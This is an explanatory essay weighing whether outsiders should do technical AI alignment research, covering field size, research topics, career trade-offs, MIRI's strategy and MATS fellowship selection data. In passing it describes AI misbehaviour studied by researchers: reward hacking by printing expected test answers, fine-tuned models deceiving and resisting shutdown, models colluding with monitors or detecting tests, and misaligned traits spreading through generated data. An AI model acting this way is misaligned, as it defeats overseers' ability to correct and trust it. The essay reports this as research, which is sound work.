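# Should Laypeople and Newcomers Do Technical AI Alignment Research? The Case For and Against

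## What alignment research involves and who counts as an outsider

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Technical alignment research works on this problem with experiments, engineering and mathematics. Separate work on law, policy and public advocacy also tries to reduce the risks from AI. The technical field is young and small. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in its guide *AI safety technical research* that the work may be the most valuable thing readers who suit it could do with their careers. The guide addresses both working engineers and people who have never tried programming.

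The problem starts with how developers build modern AI systems such as large language models (the kind of program behind a chatbot). Developers set up a training process that scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The score is meant to reflect what the developers want, but an output can score highly without being what they want.

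Suppose a company wants to train a model to write working software. It runs each program the model writes against twenty automatic tests and rewards the model for each test the program passes. A program can pass all twenty by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers, but it would be useless on any other input. This program earns the same reward as one that works, so if the model happens on the shortcut more often, training will strengthen the shortcut. This can happen without any malfunction, because the reward depends only on passing the tests.

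More tests would help in this case, but they help less as systems improve, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that its examiners miss and people struggle to judge work they could not do themselves. 80,000 Hours fears that future systems could form and carry out plans that leave humanity with little influence over its own future, though it says it is uncertain about all of this. It argues that any practical solution must keep the system useful enough to compete with less safe ones, and must continue to work as systems become more powerful.

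### What researchers do all day

Most of the work is empirical and consists of experiments on existing models, which require a great deal of programming. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety describes a new line of experiments that illustrates the routine. A researcher trains an existing model further on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, then tests it on unrelated matters. The model can then deceive, give harmful advice and resist shutdown, although nobody trained it to do any of this. The idea is simple, but it takes time to collect the examples, write the training code, score the answers, and repeat the procedure with harmless examples to make sure that the bad ones caused the change.

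Interpretability researchers search a model's internal numbers for a pattern that accompanies, say, refusing a request, then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the refusals change. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. Researchers on "AI control" assume that a model is already working against its users and design safeguards that would still let people get useful work out of it. Large teams at AI companies do what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, the everyday tuning of commercial models to give better answers.

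Theorists mostly reason about systems that do not exist yet. A theorist might define a property that a safe system should have, then look for an algorithm with that property or a way to check whether a given system has it. In one programme covered by Arb Research's review, researchers try to prove that a safety procedure would guarantee a certain behaviour if it had unlimited data and training time. In another, agent foundations, they look for exact mathematical definitions of notions such as agency, optimisation and decision, which they hope could form the basis of a design for a safe superhuman system. Theorists produce definitions and proofs, though many of their attempts fail.

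The two styles also aim at different standards of safety. Arb Research describes iterative alignment as engineering for the average case and agent foundations as work for the worst case, where a system is very capable and badly misaligned. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot survey of published alignment papers, in which none of the papers on interpretability or on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers) tested the worst case. No paper in the pilot had its results independently verified. The pilot precedes a study of at least 30 papers, so its findings deserve little weight on their own. Still, a newcomer who builds on a published result may well be the first person outside the original team to check it.

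Research leads propose projects, set their direction and manage the people on them, while research contributors carry the projects out. Leads need research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, and 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of them have a PhD. Many contributors to empirical research are software engineers, and employers care more about what they can build than what they have studied. Google DeepMind's safety team said that, as a rough test, its research engineers should be able to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

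80,000 Hours suggests that people considering theoretical alignment research ask whether they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few organisations that hire theoretical contributors, said in 2023 that it would take people with no research background. It looked for original ideas on open problems, practice in proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge, and long thought about alignment. None of these criteria requires a degree in AI, but most people would need years to acquire the necessary ability.

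### How many people do it

Estimates of the field's size range from a few hundred to a few thousand people, mostly because they count different things. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives "a few dozen" people working full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and both figures include policy and other non-technical work. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reproduces 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2022, which was that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with 90% confidence that the number was between 200 and 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 300 technical workers. 80,000 Hours also estimated, with little confidence, that another 800 or so people worked in complementary roles.

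The most detailed recent count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He listed every organisation he could find and estimated that they had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. These match the 80,000 Hours estimate, but the match is weak confirmation because 80,000 Hours now cites him for its head counts. He fitted a curve to the technical numbers from 2010 onwards and estimated growth of 21% a year.

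McAleese says openly that these are guesses. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output, then chose a number by intuition. He also assumed that every organisation had been its present size since its founding, which inflates the early years, and he agreed with a reader who said his figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. The 2025 figure is probably too low. He counts 30 people at Google DeepMind, while another reader put its safety team above 40, and he leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. A third reader noticed that his estimates for past years rise with each revision and inferred that the present one could be 50 to 100% too low. That inference is shaky because part of the rise comes from the change in method, but 600 to 1,200 people seems a fair estimate for the technical field.

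Arb Research, however, puts iterative alignment alone at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", nearly McAleese's total for all technical research. Whether those people belong in the count depends on whether tuning a commercial chatbot is alignment research. It is by the plain definition, since the work makes a system do what its developers intend, but most people who worry about catastrophe have something else in mind. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives the broadest figure, "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI, which covers much more than technical research.

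Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for newcomers, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more than three times the technical workforce McAleese counted a year earlier. The field is already short of experienced people to supervise them.

### Which topics have grown

The mix of topics matters to outsiders because it determines which skills anyone will pay for. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The table shows the main shifts within safety research, with numbers of papers calculated from Silva's percentages.

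| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacking, defending, constraining and testing models | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

The number of theoretical papers hardly changed while the number of other papers multiplied, so theory's smaller share does not show that it collapsed. A share calculated from 34 papers is also unstable. Silva left out preprints, workshops and journals, so work that theorists post on web forums is not counted either.

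McAleese's list supports the same conclusion, however. The organisations he files under agent foundations and counts as still active in 2025 have eight people in total, compared with 122 in interpretability and 100 in evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do). The Alignment Research Center, which he files separately under theory, has four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation on his list, used to do agent foundations research, but he marks its technical work as closed in 2024 and lists it under advocacy from then on.

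How fast safety research has grown depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition than Silva's, one that includes the general robustness and explainability of AI systems. Among the papers covered by both classifications, Silva classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety and moved most of the others to general reliability or ordinary machine learning. A broader definition would make theory's share even smaller.

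So the openings are mainly for people who can train, probe and attack language models. 80,000 Hours likewise reports fewer jobs in theory, with most of the junior ones probably going to doctoral students. But paper counts and job openings don't show that theory needs people less, since one more theorist among a dozen might matter more than one more red-teamer among hundreds.

### Laypeople, newcomers and professionals from other fields

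Three groups of people ask whether they should join, and the obstacles they face have little in common.

Laypeople have no training in programming, mathematics or research, and would work on alignment in their spare time. They cannot start in any of the roles described above, since 80,000 Hours treats a quantitative background as a requirement. It suggests that beginners try the programming language Python, then linear algebra, calculus and probability, then some deep learning, and it warns that learning these skills can take several years. Someone who has learned them is no longer a layperson. For most laypeople, the practical question is whether the training would be worth those years or whether they can do something useful without it.

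Newcomers, such as a software engineer or a physicist who programs, have relevant technical or research skills but have never used them on alignment. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year. The supply of newcomers could be very large. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many of the roughly three million staff at a group of IT consultancies could do machine-learning research, and a work trial of several days to check that they can. The paper assumes that technical talent is the field's bottleneck, which is in some tension with 80,000 Hours' warning that jobs are hard to get even for people with the right background.

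Professionals from other fields bring expertise from outside machine learning. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen, and a psychologist knows how to run a study with human subjects. Experienced managers may be the easiest to place, because 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers. Demand for biologists' and psychologists' skills is harder to see in the published work. Silva, whose paper criticises the field for ignoring harm to Black communities, found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and about 1% include a study of people, compared with roughly 10% of AI ethics papers. The shortage of such studies could mean that the field needs psychologists, or that it isn't prepared to use their skills.

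### Three meanings of "should"

People who disagree about whether outsiders should do alignment research are often answering different questions.

Even competent alignment research may not lower the risk from AI. 80,000 Hours lists a real chance of doing harm among the career's drawbacks, and reports that some researchers believe others' approaches make catastrophe more likely. A method such as RLHF can make a model easier to sell as well as better behaved. Someone in the field will probably think a newcomer's work is useless, whatever the topic.

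Even useful research can be the wrong choice if the person has a better option. 80,000 Hours recommends technical research, but it also recommends fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and supporting other people who work on AI risk. It says, and leaders across the field broadly agreed, that many people now in research or policy should be doing fieldbuilding instead. 80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organisation, which is a reason to give its advice somewhat less weight, but it is right to compare research with the alternatives.

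Alignment research is often good for the people who get hired to do it. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and 80,000 Hours thinks that safety researchers at the leading companies often earn more. It also warns that entry is very competitive and that the jobs are concentrated in a few places, mainly the Bay Area and London. An engineer could get one of these jobs, enjoy it and do it well without reducing the risk from AI, if the next applicant would have done the same work.

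## How one more researcher could reduce the risk

The usual argument for becoming an alignment researcher is that advanced AI could be disastrous if it pursues the wrong aims, and technical research could remove the cause. Because very few people do this research, the argument goes, one more person could matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours recommends the career on these grounds. The premises are plausible, but they aren't enough to establish the conclusion.

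### From the danger to the extra person

The argument depends on misaligned AI being dangerous in a way that people could not repair afterwards. Most technologies become safe through failures. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what happened and manufacturers change the part that broke. A very capable AI system with the wrong aims might resist being corrected or shut down, because either would stop it from achieving those aims. This is why 80,000 Hours treats misalignment as a threat to civilisation and not only as a product fault.

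Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so the claim rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Milder faults in present systems provide some evidence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post whose author does technical alignment research, lists dishonesty and reward hacking (taking shortcuts, as the program that printed the expected answers did) among the problems researchers have not fully solved. These faults show that developers cannot yet fully control what training produces, but not that a more capable system would resist correction. Someone who thinks such resistance very unlikely should value alignment research much less.

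Technical research is the most direct response to the danger. A law can forbid companies to release a system that deceives its operators, but someone still has to work out how to build one that doesn't, or how to tell whether a system is deceptive.

The advantage is smaller than it looks because alignment prevents only one kind of disaster. A system that does exactly what its operators intend would also help a government that wanted to create a new pathogen or permanently surveil its citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) says that misuse, lasting totalitarian rule and other risks like these could plausibly account for most of the bad outcomes, though it calls this highly uncertain.

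A method also doesn't reduce risk until developers use it. Suppose a researcher finds a way to detect when a model is lying. Other researchers have to confirm the result, and a company has to build the method into its training or testing. The method then has to keep working on the company's next, more capable model, and all of this has to happen before that model can do serious damage. The company may refuse to use the method if it makes its product slower or more expensive than a rival's. 80,000 Hours therefore expects that even a technical breakthrough would need governance measures to ensure that companies apply it consistently. Some technical research, such as the work on AI control, doesn't try to fix the source of the problem.

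The field's small size matters because each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before. In a small field, a newcomer can take up a promising question that nobody has worked on, while in a crowded field the good questions are already taken. A common assumption is that the total value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, which makes the value of one more person inversely proportional to the number already there. 80,000 Hours bases its claim that the field is neglected on the 2022 figure of 300 technical workers. Under the logarithmic assumption, one more person would add half as much as in 2022 if the field now has 600 workers, and a quarter as much if it has 1,200.

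The logarithmic relationship is only an assumption. A field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case even the first few recruits add little. 80,000 Hours considers the problem "moderately tractable" but is highly uncertain about that too.

A field that needs researchers may still be unable to use another applicant. 80,000 Hours says jobs are hard to get because the field is short of managers. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' co-founder Benjamin Todd (interviewed in Qureshi, 2026). At that rate, the list would take about four to seven and a half years. If METR is short of people who can run these projects, the right recruit would do work that nobody else would get to for years, but if it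 is short of money or managers, one more good applicant adds nothing. Todd brings up the backlog as a reason to donate, which suggests that money is at least part of the limit.

### What one person adds

A field can be immensely valuable while one more member adds very little to it. A formula helps to keep the two apart. This one is only bookkeeping, devised for the comparison, and nobody can measure its terms precisely:

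expected effect = p × (v − r) − h

Here p is the chance that the person ends up doing useful work, v is the value of that work, r is the value of the work that the person they replace would have done, and h is the expected harm.

In an example with invented numbers, a software engineer who wants to move into alignment research has a 10% chance of getting a post. If she gets it, she will produce 20% more than the runner-up, whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If the runner-up's output counts as 1, then r is 1 and v is 1.2. Leaving harm aside for now, her expected effect from trying is 0.10 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.02, or 2% of one researcher's output. Fifty people like her would have to try for the field to gain the equivalent of one researcher.

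Most of her work doesn't count toward her effect because the runner-up would have done it anyway. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, r would be zero and her effect would be 0.12, six times as large. An applicant should therefore find out how good the other applicants are, and whether the employer would hire anyone if it didn't hire her. Someone who starts a project that nobody else would have started, or checks a published result that nobody else would have checked, has a low r even without exceptional ability. The work still has to be worth doing, since v can also be zero.

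Suppose the runner-up finds another alignment job and does half as much useful work there as he would have done in the first one. The field then loses only 0.5 when the engineer takes his place, and her expected effect rises to 0.10 × (1.2 − 0.5), or 0.07. If he takes that second job from somebody else, the gain shrinks again, and so on down the chain of applicants. Her effect therefore depends a lot on whether the people the field turns away leave it or find other ways to contribute.

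The figure of 1.2 is an average, and in research a few projects account for much of the progress. The average could come from steady work slightly better than the runner-up's, or from a 99% chance of exactly matching the runner-up and a 1% chance of doing 21 times as much. The runner-up might also have had a breakthrough, so the possibility of one isn't enough to justify a long shot. The engineer needs some reason, such as an unusual idea or a rare combination of skills, to think her chance of one is better than his.

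Alignment research can also do harm, for example by making a dangerous system more capable. An expected harm of 0.02 would be enough to cancel the engineer's entire gain in the first calculation. But h includes only harm that would not have happened without her. If the runner-up would have done the same harmful work in the same job, her taking it adds nothing to h.

The formula leaves out what people give up by trying and what they keep if they fail. An engineer who studies machine learning for a year and doesn't get a job in alignment has given up a year of other work but learned skills that other employers want. 80,000 Hours notes that people who start in technical research can sometimes move into governance, where few others have technical training.

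### The next best option

An expected effect of 2% means little until the engineer compares it with what she could do instead. Even if research is the most direct way to reduce the risk from AI, it may not be the most effective way for her. Surgery is the most direct treatment for appendicitis, but a hospital accountant who wants to save lives will probably save more by keeping the hospital solvent than by applying to medical school.

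Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the engineer could also apply for jobs in technical governance, where people use technical expertise to shape policy, for instance by working out how a regulator could test a model for dangerous abilities. She has a 40% chance of getting one, and she would do 30% more than the runner-up. Her expected effect is 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.12 of a governance worker's output. She would do more good in research only if a researcher's output were worth more than six times a governance worker's, so even if she believed it was worth three times as much, governance would be the better choice.

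Some evidence suggests that real engineers face choices like this. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* reports that so few people in governance and policy have quantitative backgrounds that employers often value even modest technical credentials. In the formula, p is higher and r is lower. The pay is well below what the same skills earn in industry. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, government roles also carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance work, and the people in them can find it hard to know whether a policy they helped enact did any good. Most federal roles require US citizenship, which rules out many readers.

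80,000 Hours used to rank technical research above AI governance and policy, but reversed the order in August 2024. Its nine reasons included that the number of governance jobs had risen sharply, governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier, and governance was a less developed field than technical research. It had also seen many people with technical talent and track records choose governance because they expected to make a bigger difference there. Other reasons were that companies had begun to lobby against risk-reducing policy, and that decisions about the pace of AI development might be necessary to give technical researchers more time. 80,000 Hours added that technical research was still extremely valuable and would easily be many people's best option.

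No later ranking seems to have replaced this one. In June 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' website still listed governance and policy first among its AI career paths and technical research second, but menu order is weaker evidence than a stated ranking. Some of the reasons for the change have also aged. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argued early in 2026 that governments were failing to prepare for AI, which could mean either that governance needs more people or that the people already there are making no progress.

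Career rankings compare the typical person in each career. 80,000 Hours says that a person's impact within technical research probably depends mainly on how well the role suits them, and the same seems likely to be true across careers. A gifted experimentalist who dislikes meetings should not go into policy just because it has risen in a ranking.

### Whether research can succeed in time

Even an irreplaceable researcher achieves little if the results come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to alignment around 2003, came to expect that outcome. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. Nate Soares, who wrote its strategy update in 2020, said that this programme had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.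 It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In its view, most of them either worked on questions outside the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away.

MIRI wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Failing that, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to order a halt later. It called such efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

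MIRI kept to its new course for the rest of the year. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named communication and policy change as the top priority and said MIRI had become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. A member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, said MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had created a technical governance team. MIRI therefore still had uses for technical skill, though they had changed.

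The change deserves some weight because MIRI's long history and skills in research gave it an incentive to go on believing in research. But MIRI's experience is mostly evidence about the approaches it tried. A commenter on its announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. On this view, the field needs more people who think differently, which is an argument for outsiders doing research.

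This argument is limited because people remember Einstein and forget the many others who rejected the physics of their day and were wrong. An outsider's different assumptions are more likely to be mistaken than revolutionary. Still, the guess of 10 to 20 people suggests that nobody has tested original approaches enough to call them hopeless.

People inside MIRI disagreed as well. In a note to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart argued that research remained the organisation's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as research on safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky were far more pessimistic, and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting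 technical alignment.

If MIRI is right about the time available, v is close to zero for nearly every alignment researcher, however talented, unless governments slow development down. If they did, researchers would still have to solve the problem, and a larger and better-trained field could make better use of the extra years. Policy and research are therefore partly complements. MIRI said as much when it kept some research going while doubting that the work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. A newcomer who accepts MIRI's argument could reasonably go into policy now, or could learn to do research and gamble that others will secure enough time for it.

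### What work on present systems has achieved

Many researchers would reply that their work already helps. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, from early 2026, argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned by several measures, including how closely they follow developers' written specifications. It once seemed that this progress might stop when people could no longer reliably supervise everything models do, because RLHF depends on human judgements. Models have now reached that point, and alignment has kept improving, partly because developers can use some models to monitor others.

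This monitoring works only while the models doing it don't collude with the models they watch. The post reported no very significant scheming or collusion in the models of early 2026 and called this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. Newer, more autonomous systems could behave differently. If models did begin to scheme, researchers might be unable to measure their alignment, because models can often tell when somebody is testing them.

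The post's graphs show its author's impressions, not measurements, as its title indicates. The author is a well-placed expert who has an interest in technical research succeeding, but is not especially optimistic. The author thinks that alignment has improved too slowly for the growing stakes, rejects the hope that present models are aligned well enough to finish the work of alignment themselves, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiments. The author also doubts that a pause in AI development is feasible or that governments would use one wisely.

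MIRI could accept all of these observations and still disagree with the conclusion. A model that follows instructions better is safer and more useful today, but MIRI worries about systems smarter than people and doubts that most current work addresses the difficulties they will bring. Better scores on present models can't show whether the same methods will work on those systems. The scores are still evidence against the view that alignment research achieves nothing, and researchers can build on these improvements if the change from present systems to more capable ones is gradual.

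It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people who joined the field out of concern about risk. Customers want models that follow instructions, so companies would have paid for much of this work anyway. For that work, r is high and one more researcher changes little. A newcomer probably adds more by working on a problem whose solution matters for later systems but would make little money now.

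### If time is short

How long a newcomer has depends on how fast AI develops, which matters most for someone who needs years of training. In Qureshi's May 2026 interview, Todd sets out three scenarios, ranging from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can outperform people at most tasks) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Forecasters he had spoken to in the Bay Area gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research during 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of such automation by the end of 2028. Many of the people Todd cites work at the companies building these systems, so they know the work firsthand but may also be too ready to believe in it.

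If Clark's figure is right, there is at most a 40% chance that AI research will still not be automated by the end of 2029. That is bad news for a layperson who would need until then to become employable. If the training were useless once research was automated, the invented 10% chance of a useful post would fall to 4%, and the expected effect would fall from 2% to 0.8% of a researcher's output. That assumption is harsh, since people may still have useful research to do after AI systems take over much of it. The estimate would barely change for an experienced engineer who could start within a few months.

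Todd's advice reflects this. He still wants more technical researchers, but he says many organisations name operations as their biggest talent shortage, which includes management, hiring, accounting and the other work of running an organisation. Communications is another large gap, and government and policy still need people. He thinks newcomers can get into these roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. 80,000 Hours chose which organisations to survey, so the answers describe the part of the field it already thinks effective. Still, managers at those organisations know best which posts they struggle to fill.

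A year earlier, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) had given another reason to hurry, that people have limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settle. This favours people who can already influence them. Todd's example is a senior government official, who has far more influence now than a new graduate. The graduate may do better to prepare for a slower scenario and have most of their effect later, because not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. The same may be true of a layperson who would enjoy studying mathematics and programming for several years and could use those skills in other work if AGI came first.

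## Courses, fellowships and jobs: how people get in and how many do not

A newcomer to research usually takes an introductory course, does a first project under supervision, then competes for a full-time fellowship and finally for a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, arranges several dozen programmes in roughly this order. Anyone can start at the lowest level, which includes self-study, hackathons and reading groups. The next level is structured courses that are easy to get into, such as BlueDot's, followed by programmes like SPAR and AI Safety Camp, where beginners work on a real project. The competitive fellowships are at the top. The post's author sorted the programmes with help from the AI model Claude and calls the result "somewhat vibes based". One reader thought it absurd to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp at the same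 level as ERA, and suggested separating part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones.

Some people do progress from one program to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who went directly between SPAR and the MATS fellowship, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between MATS and ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering. MATS has had several hundred fellows since 2021, so most of them probably came by another route.

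MATS is the best-documented of the fellowships. On its page *Summer 2026*, MATS announced its largest programme to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It offered fellows 12 weeks of research with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. MATS said that about three quarters of fellows continue in a funded extension of six to twelve months.

Fellows can do serious research from the start. In a similar programme at Anthropic, fellows took a model with a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same base model.

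### What applicants have to do

One successful applicant describes the autumn 2026 round in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The first form required a résumé, two essays and the names of referees, and took about two hours. Two tests of about 90 minutes each followed a week later. One was a coding test on writing evaluations of a language model's outputs. In the other, which tested research taste, the applicant read about a fictional situation involving AI and had to propose explanations and decide which to investigate first.

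The applicant then had about a week to apply to individual streams, each of which is a mentor or team that picks its own fellows. The applicant answered fourteen questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words in 20 to 25 hours. Eight streams rejected the application. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, held a 25-minute interview that began with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before, and then made an offer. The whole process took 35 to 40 hours.

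The applicant, who urges people to apply even if they feel unqualified, had no machine learning on their résumé and a coding score that seemed to be among the lowest. The résumé did include a first-author paper on automated planning, two mathematics papers and an internship at a large technology company. The story is therefore encouraging for a newcomer with research experience in another subject, but it offers very little to a layperson.

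Most people who put this kind of effort into a MATS application don't get an offer. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on an application that reached a three-hour work test and ended without an offer. Some of that time was still useful, because other fellowships ask similar questions and yeedrag could reuse the answers.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

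The fullest evidence on selection is a set of 31 unsigned statistical analyses of five cohorts at MATS (2026). They very probably come from MATS staff or someone working for them, since they use internal applicant records and recommend changes to the next round. They read like internal working papers, and in several places the text does not match the tables.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026.

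| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 40% |
| Had a test, interview or other contact with a stream | 519 | 65% |
| Appeared on a stream's ranked list | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

About 5.7% of applicants received an offer, or nearly 16% of those who reached the last stage. Other pages in the set put the last stage at about 600 people. Part of the gap probably comes from alternative routes, since another analysis counts 133 people who got in because a language model matched them with a particular stream and 14 who got in on a high coding score.

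A language model did the first screen, and also graded the materials that decided who reached the last stage. For applicants to empirical research, MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skill × relevance + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical skill score, general software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Research relevance was scored 1 for work directly related to the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent work and 0.60 for distant work. A scientist with otherwise top marks would therefore lose a fifth of the total if her research was in a distant field. This puts professionals from other fields at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than having no research record.

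Each stream then applied its own standards. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams put most weight on mathematics and relevant research, while AI control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. An engineer who was a weak candidate for an interpretability stream could therefore be a strong one for a control stream with the same application.

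### Whether the process finds good researchers

In three earlier cohorts, MATS gave applicants a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and with the ratings that mentors gave during the fellowship. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the fellows, those with higher scores did not tend to get better ratings from mentors (the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

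The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody rated the people MATS turned away. Someone who got in despite a poor coding score probably had other strengths, such as a publication or an excellent reference, which would hide any advantage that coding skill gives. The test might still be good at identifying people who could not do the work at all. In summer 2026, five of the 14 applicants who reached the last stage on their coding scores made a stream's ranked list, compared with none of the 14 who had only just qualified in the normal way.

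The rest of the application doesn't predict ratings very well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used education, test scores and reviewers' grades together to predict how mentors would rate fellows in three cohorts. These features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings between fellows. The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort. With just 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, a formula that combines several features will fit some chance patterns, which inflates the percentages. The absence of rejected applicants lowers them. About a quarter is a reasonable but very imprecise summary.

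The ratings themselves may be poor measures of research ability. Mentors scored fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, yet a single overall impression explains 60 to 70% of the variation across all four. A mentor who likes a fellow's work seems to give higher scores on everything, which may partly explain why the ratings were hard to predict.

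MATS concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ordering the best fifth is "largely guesswork". The scores from the formula above support the first claim, because among the people who reached the last stage, streams almost never ranked those with the lowest scores.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of returning applicants made a ranked list in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. In empirical research, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach the last stage and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to make a list (25.9% against 14.6%). The later step contributed slightly more to the gap, although the analysis attributes most of it to the early stages. Some of the advantage must come from who chooses to return, since people who came close are more likely to try again than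 people who were rejected early, so a rejected applicant who has learned nothing new can't expect reapplying to make them 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

### Thousands of applicants and too few mentors

MATS is not unusually hard to get into. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) reviewed the previous three years of published writing on hiring in the field and reported acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships, a figure from her own unpublished research. She also expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. Żurek had been around the field for four months. She says her sources, except those on grantmaking, come heavily from MATS and its staff, so her review is not fully independent of MATS's own analyses.

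Competition for MATS has increased. Ryan Kidd of MATS once put its acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, published by MATS, counts 878 completed applications for one earlier cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS has responded by adding places, and it began running three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

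Training programmes can't add places indefinitely, because fellows need mentors. At MATS's ratio of 100 mentors to 120 fellows, training 2,000 to 2,500 fellows at once would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentors, more than the 600 to 1,200 people who seem to do technical alignment research. Programmes manage by running at different times of year, sharing mentors and giving each mentor more fellows, but none of this does much to increase the number of experienced researchers.

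Employers have the same problem. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They said talented junior researchers were arriving faster than organisations could absorb them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to hire may still have nobody to supervise a new one. It then looks for someone who needs little supervision, usually someone already senior. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

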